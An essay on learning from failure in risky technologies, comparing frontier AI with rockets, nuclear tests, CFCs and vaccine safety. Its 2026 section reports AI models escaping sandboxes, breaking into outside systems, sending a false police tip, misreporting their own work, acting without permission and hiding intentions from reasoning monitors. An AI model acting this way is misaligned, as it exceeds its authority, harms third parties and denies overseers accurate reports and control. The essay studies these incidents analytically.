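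| Many systems could succeed by seeking power separately within a short time | A war, a disaster or one system's rebellion prompts many others to act | Worse still, because preventing coordination isn't enough |
| Many systems could succeed by seeking power separately over a long time | People fail to contain one case after another | Better than over a short time, because people can notice and correct each case |

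This gives developers something useful to do besides perfecting alignment, especially in the first situation. Yudkowsky replies that a plan to have several superintelligences restrain one another would also get only one try. The superintelligences might also reach an agreement that left people out. Carlsmith's proposals would postpone some critical tries and might prevent others, but Carlsmith expects at least some kinds to be hard to avoid if AI development continues unabated. People may also not recognise a critical try when it comes, because each new system may have only a slightly better chance of taking over than the one before.

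### How much carries over

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that he disagrees with Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith about how far evidence from systems that cannot do great harm applies to systems that can. Neither side denies that there may be a first critical try or that weaker systems provide some evidence about it. One commenter complained that the essay's arguments don't establish how far that evidence applies.

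A similar argument followed when the first complete Starship exploded in 2023. Yudkowsky used the explosion to illustrate how far people are from getting something as hard as AGI right the first time. A critic replied that SpaceX had chosen to risk a cheap failure because succeeding the first time would have been expensive, and that the useful question was how much more a first-time success would cost. Developers could manage if avoiding failure added 10% to the cost of AI, but if it multiplied the cost by ten, somebody would have to solve a hard political problem.

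Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a planned system, powerful enough to do irreversible harm, will have a fault that leads it to do so. They test a weaker version first. Let r be the chance that the weaker version reveals the fault, if the powerful one is going to have it. Assuming that the test never raises a false alarm, the risk that remains after a clean result is

0.1 × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × r).

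Here r is the chance that a test reveals a fault if one exists. If r is 90%, a clean test cuts the risk of a fault from 10% to about 1%. If r is 50%, the risk is still about 5%, and if r is 10%, it is about 9%. Repeating the test helps if the fault appears at random, but not if it appears only when the system has real power, because tests without that power can't reveal it.

For rocket engines, r is fairly high because a weak part tends to break on a test stand for the same reasons it would in flight. Marks's point about clumsy deception suggests that r is high for AI too, while Yudkowsky's point about the loan suggests that it is low. If Wentworth is right, developers lower r whenever they train a model to pass the test.

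Researchers can't measure r for a dangerous system before one exists, but they can check how well tests of one generation of models predict the behaviour of the next, and whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another.

### Failures and corrections in 2026

Developers published a good deal of this kind of evidence in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The company's existing tests had missed some of the model's unwanted behaviour, which appeared when employees used it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, a closed environment for running software, to publish a result it had been told to share only inside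 the company. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It has a good point, because limited use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, with little harm. The episode is less reassuring about transfer, though, because OpenAI had designed its tests for shorter tasks, and they missed important behaviour when a model worked for longer. Earlier models were also a poor guide, since they had stopped at restrictions partly because they weren't persistent or skilful enough to get through.

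A more serious failure came in July. Hundreds of OpenAI's internal *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were meant to complete a cybersecurity test. They instead broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

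The replay is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded its monitoring. An incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training got past the network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. The company treated a near miss as a failure, which NASA did not do with the Shuttle's scorched O-rings.

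However, faster detection may not keep up with the models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, states that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on reading a model's written reasoning. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If more capable models leave more out of their written reasoning, r will fall as the stakes rise.

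Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Mint. The ability to withdraw an online service does not protect against a model that does harm before release. With a sufficiently capable model, the first attempt at which failure would be catastrophic could come during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the industry's older safety frameworks focused more on deploying finished models than on developing them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a *safety case*, an explicit argument that the risks are acceptable, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's abilities substantially.

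Developers have also held back models they did mean to release. In September OpenAI scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily, and Astra had improved on the latter.

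So OpenAI was willing to lose a product over a fault it could see. Its decision is much weaker evidence about faults that its tests can't detect. If a later model scores better for honesty, training may have removed the deception, or it may have left only the kinds that the tests miss. Developers can't tell which from the score alone.

Anthropic also acted on failures but was slow to find some of them. In October it reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The model sent the tip in July, but Anthropic did not discover it until late September. Anthropic considered the harm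 from these incidents minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Another failure went unnoticed for longer. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's computer during a security exercise, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed this in September, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The company added that many of these behaviours had changed considerably in later generations of Claude. This is encouraging if the changes are improvements, but it also suggests that a careful study of one generation can soon be out of date.

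There is also some evidence that corrections carry over from tests to ordinary use. OpenAI found that when its long-running model did better on the tests built from earlier failures, it also behaved more safely once back in use. Training the model to remember instructions better kept it aligned through longer tasks. But OpenAI had based those tests on failures of the same model in the same kind of work, so applying the lessons to a system capable of irreversible harm would be a much larger extrapolation.

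### The cost of stopping

Developers can learn from a failure only if they are willing to stop and study it, but stopping can put them behind competitors. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost". It said it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and it asked for shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

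These statements fit the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a cautious team may lose to a careless one. But they come from OpenAI, which benefits if the public sees its pauses as sacrifices and if its rivals have to follow the same rules, and the November statement doesn't quantify what the company lost by pausing. The pauses also show that competition didn't force the company to keep going. Altman wrote in September that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

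According to CBS News, opponents of a slowdown argue that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States. CBS also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers use to train their models, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives".

California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether the models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

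## When learning from failure is enough

OpenAI could study the Hugging Face break-in because the damage was small enough for everyone involved to carry on afterwards, which was not true for the people of Rongelap after Castle Bravo. Comparing the cases suggests that people can safely rely on learning from failure under four conditions: they can survive the failure and try again; the failure appears before they have committed widely to the technology; their trials resemble later use; and the people who decide bear most of the loss, so they have a reason to act on what they learn.

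| Case | Can people survive the failure? | Does it appear before wide commitment? | Do trials resemble later use? | Do those who decide bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's uncrewed tests | Yes | Yes, usually within minutes | Mostly, though not yet for the Moon | Mostly |
| Space Shuttle | The programme could, but the crews couldn't | Signs appeared early, but after NASA had fixed the design | Yes, apart from the weather | No, the crews did |
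| US reactors in the 1960s | Yes, though nearby towns may not recover | No | Poorly, because early reactors were small | Partly, because Congress capped liability |
| Nuclear weapons tests | Castle Bravo, yes; burning air, no | Only in the explosion itself | Poorly | Not for Bravo |
| Frontier AI | So far, yes; later, disputed | Often, so far | Disputed | Partly |

Surviving the failure is the most important of these conditions. People who survive a failure usually learn from it, even if they learn late and after other people have been harmed. American utilities met hardly any of the other conditions in the 1960s, but they still set up an inspection body after Three Mile Island. Realistic trials matter most when survival is in doubt, because they let people experience a smaller version of the failure first. SpaceX had such failures with Falcon 1 before it flew Falcon 9, and much of the argument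 about AI is over whether trials of today's models can reveal how stronger ones would fail.

Even when all four conditions hold, someone still has to act on the lesson. NASA found a damaged O-ring after the Shuttle's second flight.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

A harm can also stay hidden for decades while a technology spreads around the world. In the 1930s, chemists at General Motors turned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, into an industrial product. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) explains that earlier refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people, burn or explode if they leaked. CFCs were non-toxic, did not burn and hardly reacted with anything. Manufacturers soon also put them in spray cans and foam, and output of the two main types rose from about 20,000 tonnes in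 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974.

Output was therefore doubling about every five and a half years. At that pace, if a harm takes ten years to become visible, annual output will be about 3.6 times as high by then, or 32 times as high if output doubles every two years. So rewarding the fast spread of a product can make a failure much larger before anyone notices it, even if the harm per tonne stays the same.

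CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are stable. That stability also lets them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on land from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

The first evidence came in 1971, when the British scientist James Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica and found CFCs in the air all the way south. He wanted to use them to trace how air moves between the hemispheres and was not looking for a hazard. A funding panel had turned him down because it thought nobody could measure such tiny concentrations.

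Two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, then worked out that the gases would deplete the ozone layer. According to Schummer, this took them four months, because other researchers had already published all the data they needed. Los Alamos had taken about as long to correct its figures on lithium-7 after Castle Bravo, also mostly from existing measurements. But Molina and Rowland submitted their paper in January 1974, before anyone had seen damage to the ozone layer.

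The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans from 1978, but output in other countries kept growing. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The loss was far greater than earlier calculations had predicted, and international negotiations became urgent only then, according to the Nobel Prize press release. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which has since ended most CFC production.

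Nobody had predicted the ozone hole. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, lists in *The Ozone Hole* (2004) five conditions that must coincide to produce it, including temperatures below about −80°C and the return of sunlight after the polar night. He also explains that the loss grew so fast because this kind of ozone destruction rises with the square of the reactive chlorine, so six times the natural amount of chlorine destroys ozone 36 times as fast. Measurements from the early years of CFC use would therefore have been a poor guide to later ozone loss.

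In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world where unregulated production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. Someone relying on measurements from that region could have monitored ozone for more than 70 years without foreseeing the collapse.

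Stopping production of CFCs doesn't remove those already in the air, where they last between 40 and 150 years. At a lifetime of 100 years, 61% of the gas would remain 50 years after the last release. The damage is reversible, but only slowly, and the worst-affected areas happen to have few inhabitants, according to the book that contains Crutzen's account.

The outcome also depended on a lucky choice of chemical. Manufacturers could have used bromine instead of chlorine, and bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. Published estimates range from 45 times as effective, in Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010), to almost 100 times elsewhere. With bromine, an ozone hole could have covered the globe by the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the cause. In his Nobel lecture, Crutzen noted that before 1974 nobody had considered how either element would affect the atmosphere, and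 concluded that mankind had been "extremely lucky". It is hard to say how likely the industry was to choose bromine.

A stricter safety review of CFCs in the 1930s would probably not have helped. They would have done better on toxicity and flammability than anything they replaced, and no reviewer would have thought to ask about the stratosphere. It did help that a few people were measuring the air for other reasons.

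### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by making many small mistakes and correcting them. If people try fewer things, they discover fewer errors and leave more in place. He opposed "trial without error", the demand that developers solve the problems a technology will create before they introduce it. Nobody can predict every outcome, so this rule would forbid almost any change. Even a milder version makes new things more expensive, which keeps old hazards in use. For example, if it had kept CFCs off the market in the 1930s, people would have kept using refrigerators that could poison them.

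Wildavsky wanted people to accept small dangers in order to avoid large ones. SpaceX's uncrewed flights and the zero-power reactors of 2026 fit this description well. The American reactor boom doesn't, because utilities kept ordering large stations without waiting to see what went wrong with the first ones. By Wildavsky's argument, they should have built a few, run them for some years and then ordered more. A reward for speed can therefore undermine trial and error if it leads people to run trials faster than they can learn from them.

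His argument is weakest when nobody can test the danger on a small scale. Scientists at Los Alamos, for example, could not run a small experiment to find out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who helped to found the Hudson Institute, was more concerned about benefits that people never receive. Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation*, a text from the 1970s, sets out his case. Even small doses of aspirin can make the stomach bleed, and scientists at the time knew little about how the drug worked, so regulators might well have rejected it if it had been new. If American officials in 1890 had known that cars would one day kill more than 50,000 people a year, they would never have approved cars. Yet most Americans later preferred that death toll to a speed limit of 15 or 20 miles an hour, which would have prevented most of the deaths.

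Kahn called the failure to allow something useful a *mistake of omission*. He thought most people would rather be responsible for such a mistake than for a harmful action, even when the action does much less damage. The choice between coal and nuclear power is a good example, since a regulator who delays a reactor is rarely blamed for deaths from coal smoke.

Aspirin and cars are favourable examples, though, because they harm people one at a time and often enough for others to count the cases and respond. The United States lowered its speed limit to 55 miles an hour to save petrol, and the change also saved thousands of lives a year.

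One of Kahn's own examples limits the argument. He compared killing everyone in the next generation with killing 10% of each of the next ten, 1% of each of the next 100 or 0.1% of each of the next 1,000. If the population stays constant, all four cause the same number of deaths, but only the first ends history, and Kahn called it intolerable. So on irreversible failures, he was closer to the advocates of caution than his examples of aspirin and cars suggest.

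He thought society could tolerate the last choice much better, partly because people would hardly notice the deaths. That reason is less convincing, because people can't correct a harm they don't notice. According to the Hudson Institute, almost everyone in the debate over weapons tests in the Pacific accepted that each megaton of fission would cause about 1,000 cases of bone cancer or leukaemia worldwide. Ten megatons would then cause 10,000 cases, scattered so widely that they might never show up in the statistics, and many people called the harm negligible. More tests would have caused more of these cancers without making them any easier to detect.

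### Knowing too little, then acting too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and resist change. He concluded that people should choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to detect and reverse.

His dilemma fits American nuclear power closely, since utilities learned what large reactors were like only when dozens more were already half built.

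*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a related problem in fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish can be caught without depleting the stock, so people who profit from fishing press for an optimistic estimate, and the catch ends up too high. People might learn the limit in time if they were willing to read the evidence without bias.

The same article argues that societies escape Collingridge's dilemma more often than its strongest versions imply. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new type of engine, for example, still emits known pollutants, whose effects regulators can predict before they understand the engine. Rules often lag behind growth but then catch up. The article cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls became tighter.

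It also counts aviation and nuclear power as successes, despite their potential for rare, severe accidents. Both rely on several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, so lessons spread easily. These features help but aren't enough. A single competent operator ran the Shuttle and inspected its boosters after nearly every flight, yet still lost two crews.

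Catching up late works only if the damage fades once its cause is removed, as the article acknowledges. Coal smoke clears within weeks when a power station closes. Ending CFC emissions could not have reversed the tropical ozone collapse that Newman and colleagues simulated so quickly, because CFCs stay in the air for so long. According to the article, the most trouble is likely to come from newly discovered ways of causing harm, from risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and from technologies with broad and loosely defined uses. CFCs were a clear example of a newly discovered harm in 1974. Frontier AI arguably belongs in all three groups, which makes Collingridge's advice to keep choices reversible more attractive and harder to follow.

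Learning from failure cannot help when a single trial is irreversible. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that trial and error cannot work for these risks because nobody gets to learn from the error. People need to foresee the danger and accept the cost of preventing it before anything has gone wrong. Bostrom also thought that human instincts and institutions were badly suited to this because they had developed through plagues, wars and industrial accidents that left survivors.

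Among the five cases, relying on foresight clearly fits the question of whether a bomb could ignite the air, and it may come to fit AI. It would be a poor guide to Starship, where a ban on learning from explosions would mostly protect old rockets. Foresight also has limits. Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but they did not foresee the hole over Antarctica, which did the most to persuade governments. If people demand foresight for every technology that someone can link to a disaster, they come close to the "trial without error" that Wildavsky attacked.

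In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann was hopeful about dangerous technology, though he thought the only safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, agrees that people have handled such problems surprisingly well so far, but worries about what he calls *recipes for ruin*, simple instructions that are cheap to carry out and would let a small group do catastrophic damage. No such recipe is known today. If one became public and only one person in 100 million wanted to use it, that would be about 80 people in a world of eight billion, and a sequence of good decisions by everyone else might not be enough.

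Nielsen adds that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else exists at the time. A disease that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune. The order in which technologies arrive can therefore determine whether a failure is survivable. Speeding up vaccine development has a different effect from speeding up research that makes a virus deadlier, but a reward for fast iteration encourages both in the same way.

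### Protecting first and then testing

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and threats to the atmosphere, and asked why so few of the feared disasters had happened. They found that regulators and scientists had often improved on simple trial and error, without quite planning to. People first took precautions against the worst they could reasonably imagine. They then tested whether their fears were justified, instead of waiting for an accident, and relaxed or tightened the precautions according to the results.

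Genetic engineering shows how this can work. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that banned some experiments and required stronger containment for riskier ones. Scientists then tested one of the worst fears by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into laboratory bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH loosened its rules from the late 1970s, so the caution delayed research by a few years rather than ending the field.

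This approach would have made Castle Bravo clearly safer. Planners could have evacuated the islands based on the largest yield the fuel might conceivably produce, then used the measurements to set a smaller evacuation area for later tests. The approach also explains much of the difference between the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Three Mile Island's containment building protected people from a mistake nobody had predicted, so most of the damage was financial. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building.

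The approach requires protection that will still work if the fear turns out to be justified. Nobody could have put a containment building around the atmosphere. AI developers have sandboxes and restricted networks, and they strengthened their controls after models escaped in 2026. Before running a much more capable system, they would need to know that the containment was strong enough, but people disagree about how much tests with weaker systems can show about this.

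### Betting less than everything

The essayist Scott Alexander accepts much of the case for speed. He agrees that opponents of nuclear power did great harm by prolonging the use of fossil fuels, and notes that society mostly recovered from leaded petrol and CFCs. He considers science and technology excellent bets, but doesn't think anyone should stake everything on them.

He illustrates this with a gambler who starts with $1,000 and has a 75% chance of guessing each coin toss correctly. Each correct guess wins an amount equal to the stake, and each wrong one loses it. If the gambler stakes everything every time, the average result after 20 tosses is about $3.3m. But a single wrong guess leaves nothing, and only about one such gambler in 315 will guess all 20 correctly. A rule known as the *Kelly criterion* gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For a bet at even money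 with a probability p of winning, the fraction to stake is

2p − 1,

or half the gambler's money in this case. With the expected 15 correct guesses out of 20, someone who follows the rule ends up with about $13,700.

Alexander then imagines ten technologies that each have an even chance of going badly. If they are like nuclear power, some people die in accidents and everyone else becomes much richer. If each failure would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. A 50% risk is far too pessimistic for most technologies, and at 1% each the chance of survival is about 90%. But his distinction between risking some lives and risking everyone's doesn't depend on the odds, and people may reasonably refuse a 10% risk of extinction too.

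The Kelly criterion is the best policy for someone who values money logarithmically, but someone who cares only about the average outcome should stake everything each time. The criterion also allows a risky project that people can divide into small stakes. They can risk a little, see what happens and risk more if it goes well, which is roughly OpenAI's argument for releasing models step by step.

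But the right stake depends on the odds, and a gambler may not learn them from small bets. Suppose the true chance of guessing correctly is 60%, but a lucky run has suggested 75%. Under the rule, the gambler should stake 20% of their money at the true odds, but stakes 50% because of the mistaken estimate. The bet is still favourable, but at that stake the gambler's money shrinks by about 3% per toss in the long run. A developer who raises the stakes after a clean record can make the same mistake.

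It also matters who would bear the loss. SpaceX risked its survival on the fourth flight of Falcon 1. Its founders may have been reckless from their own point of view, but for society this was one small bet among many, because other companies would have gone on building rockets if SpaceX had failed. If there had been any real chance that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, it would have risked everyone's lives.

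### Learning when some errors are final

Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of this dispute. According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all theories of how a machine can learn by acting assume that it can recover from any mistake. Some assume that the learner is returned to its starting point at regular intervals, and others that it can always get from any situation to any other. A less obvious approach is to judge the learner only on how well it does from its current situation. A machine whose mistake has left it in a permanently bad situation then counts as a success, because no available action is better than any other. A backer who looks only at a programme's latest results makes a similar mistake.

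Plaut and colleagues dropped the assumption and gave the learner a mentor, who shows it what to do when asked. They proved that the learner's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of occasions on which it has to ask both fall towards zero over time. The learner eventually becomes almost independent without having to try every dangerous action itself.

The proof requires that lessons carry over between similar situations, though less reliably as the situations differ more, and that the learner recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. The learner does well only in comparison with its mentor, so a mentor who makes fatal mistakes can lead it to make them too.

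The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers are needed to describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The average shortfall per step is the total shortfall divided by T, the number of steps. To halve it, the learner needs 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, where n is how many numbers it takes to describe the situation. That is 16 times as many steps if n is 1 and about four million times as many if n is 10. This is a worst case, and real learners may do much better, but it suggests that a mentor is most useful in situations that people can describe fairly simply.

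The cold before Challenger's last launch was unfamiliar. Thiokol's engineers were the closest thing NASA had to a mentor, but their objections never reached the officials who made the final decision. Developers of AI far more capable than people may have no mentor with relevant experience, although they can still consult people about many of the AI's individual actions.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers a learner that cannot ask for help. In each round it sees a situation and either acts or abstains. Abstaining earns 0, while acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation, and that the reward for acting changes by at most L for each unit of distance from it.

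Suppose acting in the familiar situation earns 1 and L is 0.5. At a distance of 2, the reward for acting is at least 0, so the learner cannot lose anything. At a distance of 20, it could lose as much as 9. Liaw and Plaut give a method that tries new situations only within a limited distance and stops acting where the evidence shows that acting does harm. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the method's average loss compared with perfect choices falls towards zero.

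They also prove that if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. This rules out the usual practice of trying every option at least once. They also show that if every situation is very far from the familiar one, no method, however cautious, can guarantee good results, because the learner can't find out whether acting is safe without risking a disaster. Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence resembles this second case, while developers who expect gradual progress think that each new model will be close enough to the last.

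In this model, the learner learns nothing by abstaining, whereas people who hold back a technology can keep measuring and calculating, as physicists did with nitrogen after 1945. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe. That is roughly true for a company that delays releasing a finished AI model for a month, but it was not true for an electricity company that burned coal instead of building a reactor. The theorem therefore gives less support to caution about nuclear power than to caution about a technology that people can easily do without for a while.

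## Institutions that find rare failures early

A company with a new product seldom has a mentor to warn it of fatal mistakes, but outsiders can often supply evidence missing from its own short record. For instance, they can count injuries across millions of users or collect reports of near misses that firms would not share with each other. Many institutions that do this began after a disaster.

### The Cutter vaccine

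Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. It did well in a large field trial in 1954. Under political pressure, the US government licensed it within a day of the results' release on 12 April 1955, as Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues describe in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026).

Thirteen days later, officials heard of a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after an injection of vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California. Five more cases were reported the next day, and the day after that the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall all its vaccine. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) counted 69 cases of polio, 59 of them paralytic, among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine. That was 17 cases per 100,000 people in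 a month, compared with less than 1 for the other manufacturers' vaccines. Paralysis also usually began in the injected limb, which pointed to the vaccine.

Investigators traced the outbreak to two lots of vaccine, according to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*. Of the 260 cases they reviewed, 94 were people who had received the vaccine, and the other 166 had caught the virus from them, mostly within their families. Dhawan and colleagues put the final toll at 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead.

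Formaldehyde did not always kill the virus on schedule, and before the outbreak manufacturers fairly often found live virus in batches that should have been ready. But government scientists approved most lots by reading the manufacturer's records, which covered only the batches the company wanted to sell. The Public Health Service had never asked about the discarded batches, and it learned of these near misses only after the outbreak.

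The field trial could not have revealed this problem. It showed that the vaccine was safe when manufacturers made it properly, but not that every factory would keep doing so.

A staged release might have revealed the problem with Cutter's polio vaccine earlier. About 1 in 7,000 of Cutter's recipients became paralysed. At that rate, if each manufacturer had first supplied 20,000 children and then waited three weeks, there would have been a 94% chance of at least one case in Cutter's first stage. Waiting in April would have done little harm, since polio was mainly a summer disease. But the live virus was concentrated in certain lots, so a first stage of 20,000 doses from a good lot would have missed the problem.

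The government suspended the whole vaccination programme on 8 May and began restarting it five days later with other manufacturers' vaccine. It made its production standards compulsory, sent inspectors into factories more often and created a larger vaccine regulator. Manufacturers had to supply a full production history, including the failures. The unit that had tracked the polio cases became a model for national monitoring of other diseases.

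### Harms too rare for a trial

Paralysis from Cutter's vaccine was common by the standards of modern vaccine safety. A large trial today might enrol 30,000 people and give half of them a placebo. If the vaccine seriously harms 1 person in 100,000, there is a 14% chance that the trial will see any cases among the 15,000 vaccinated people. Vaccinating all 30,000 would raise the chance to 26% but leave no comparison group. A trial would need to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and one case would prove little, because people also fall ill by coincidence.

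In a trial of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine with about 44,000 people, one vaccinated man developed a blood clot in the veins of the brain together with a low platelet count. This combination is odd because platelets help blood to clot. Investigators could not tell from one patient whether the vaccine was responsible.

The United States authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. By 13 April, after nearly seven million doses, doctors had reported six cases of the same combination of clotting and low platelets, and health agencies recommended a pause. Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) counted 17 cases after almost eight million doses (*Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). By the end of August there were 54 cases and eight deaths in 14.1 million doses, or 3.8 cases per million, according to Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) (*Use of the Janssen (Johnson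 & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). Among women in their thirties the rate was 10.6 per million, or about 1 in 100,000, as in the example. AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way, had a rate of 14.9 per million first doses in Britain (*Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19*).

Six reports stood out among thousands because the illness was unusual and because European doctors had already described it after AstraZeneca's vaccine. A more common illness would probably have escaped notice. About 800,000 Americans have a heart attack each year, so among eight million adults roughly 950 will have one in any two weeks. If the vaccine had caused heart attacks at the same rate as these clots, it would have added about 30, which is about as much as the total varies by chance.

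Surveillance also finds only what doctors can diagnose. Reported rates of this clotting ranged from 0.2 per million doses in Asian countries to 17.6 in Nordic ones, and *Responding to COVID-19 vaccine-related safety events* notes that poorer countries often lacked the means to detect it. Some of the difference may be real, though. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports that South Africa had only two mild cases in more than 9.5 million people despite careful monitoring.

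The American pause lasted ten days, and vaccination then resumed with a warning. Oliver and colleagues later estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent about 3,700 hospital admissions over six months and cause eight cases of clotting and five of a nerve disorder. So the vaccine was much better than none. By December 2021 safer vaccines were plentiful, and the government's advisers voted 15 to 0 to recommend them over this one.

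Detecting the problem did less to help the patients who developed clots. Three of the 15 people who developed clots after the pause died, compared with five of the 39 before it. These numbers are too small to compare closely, but the clots often progressed too fast for treatment to help.

### Near misses in the air

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

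The FAA set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

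A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, because the department includes the FAA, which the board may need to blame for a crash. The board can't enforce its recommendations, but it publishes them.

The evidence that such institutions work is clearest for single hazards. By NASA's count, sudden changes in the wind caused or contributed to 26 major US airliner accidents that killed 620 people between 1964 and 1985. Investigators identified the pattern, researchers worked out how to detect the danger and fly out of it, and in 1988 the FAA required warning equipment and better training. The last deadly US airline crash in a microburst, a violent downdraught that produces such changes, was in 1994.

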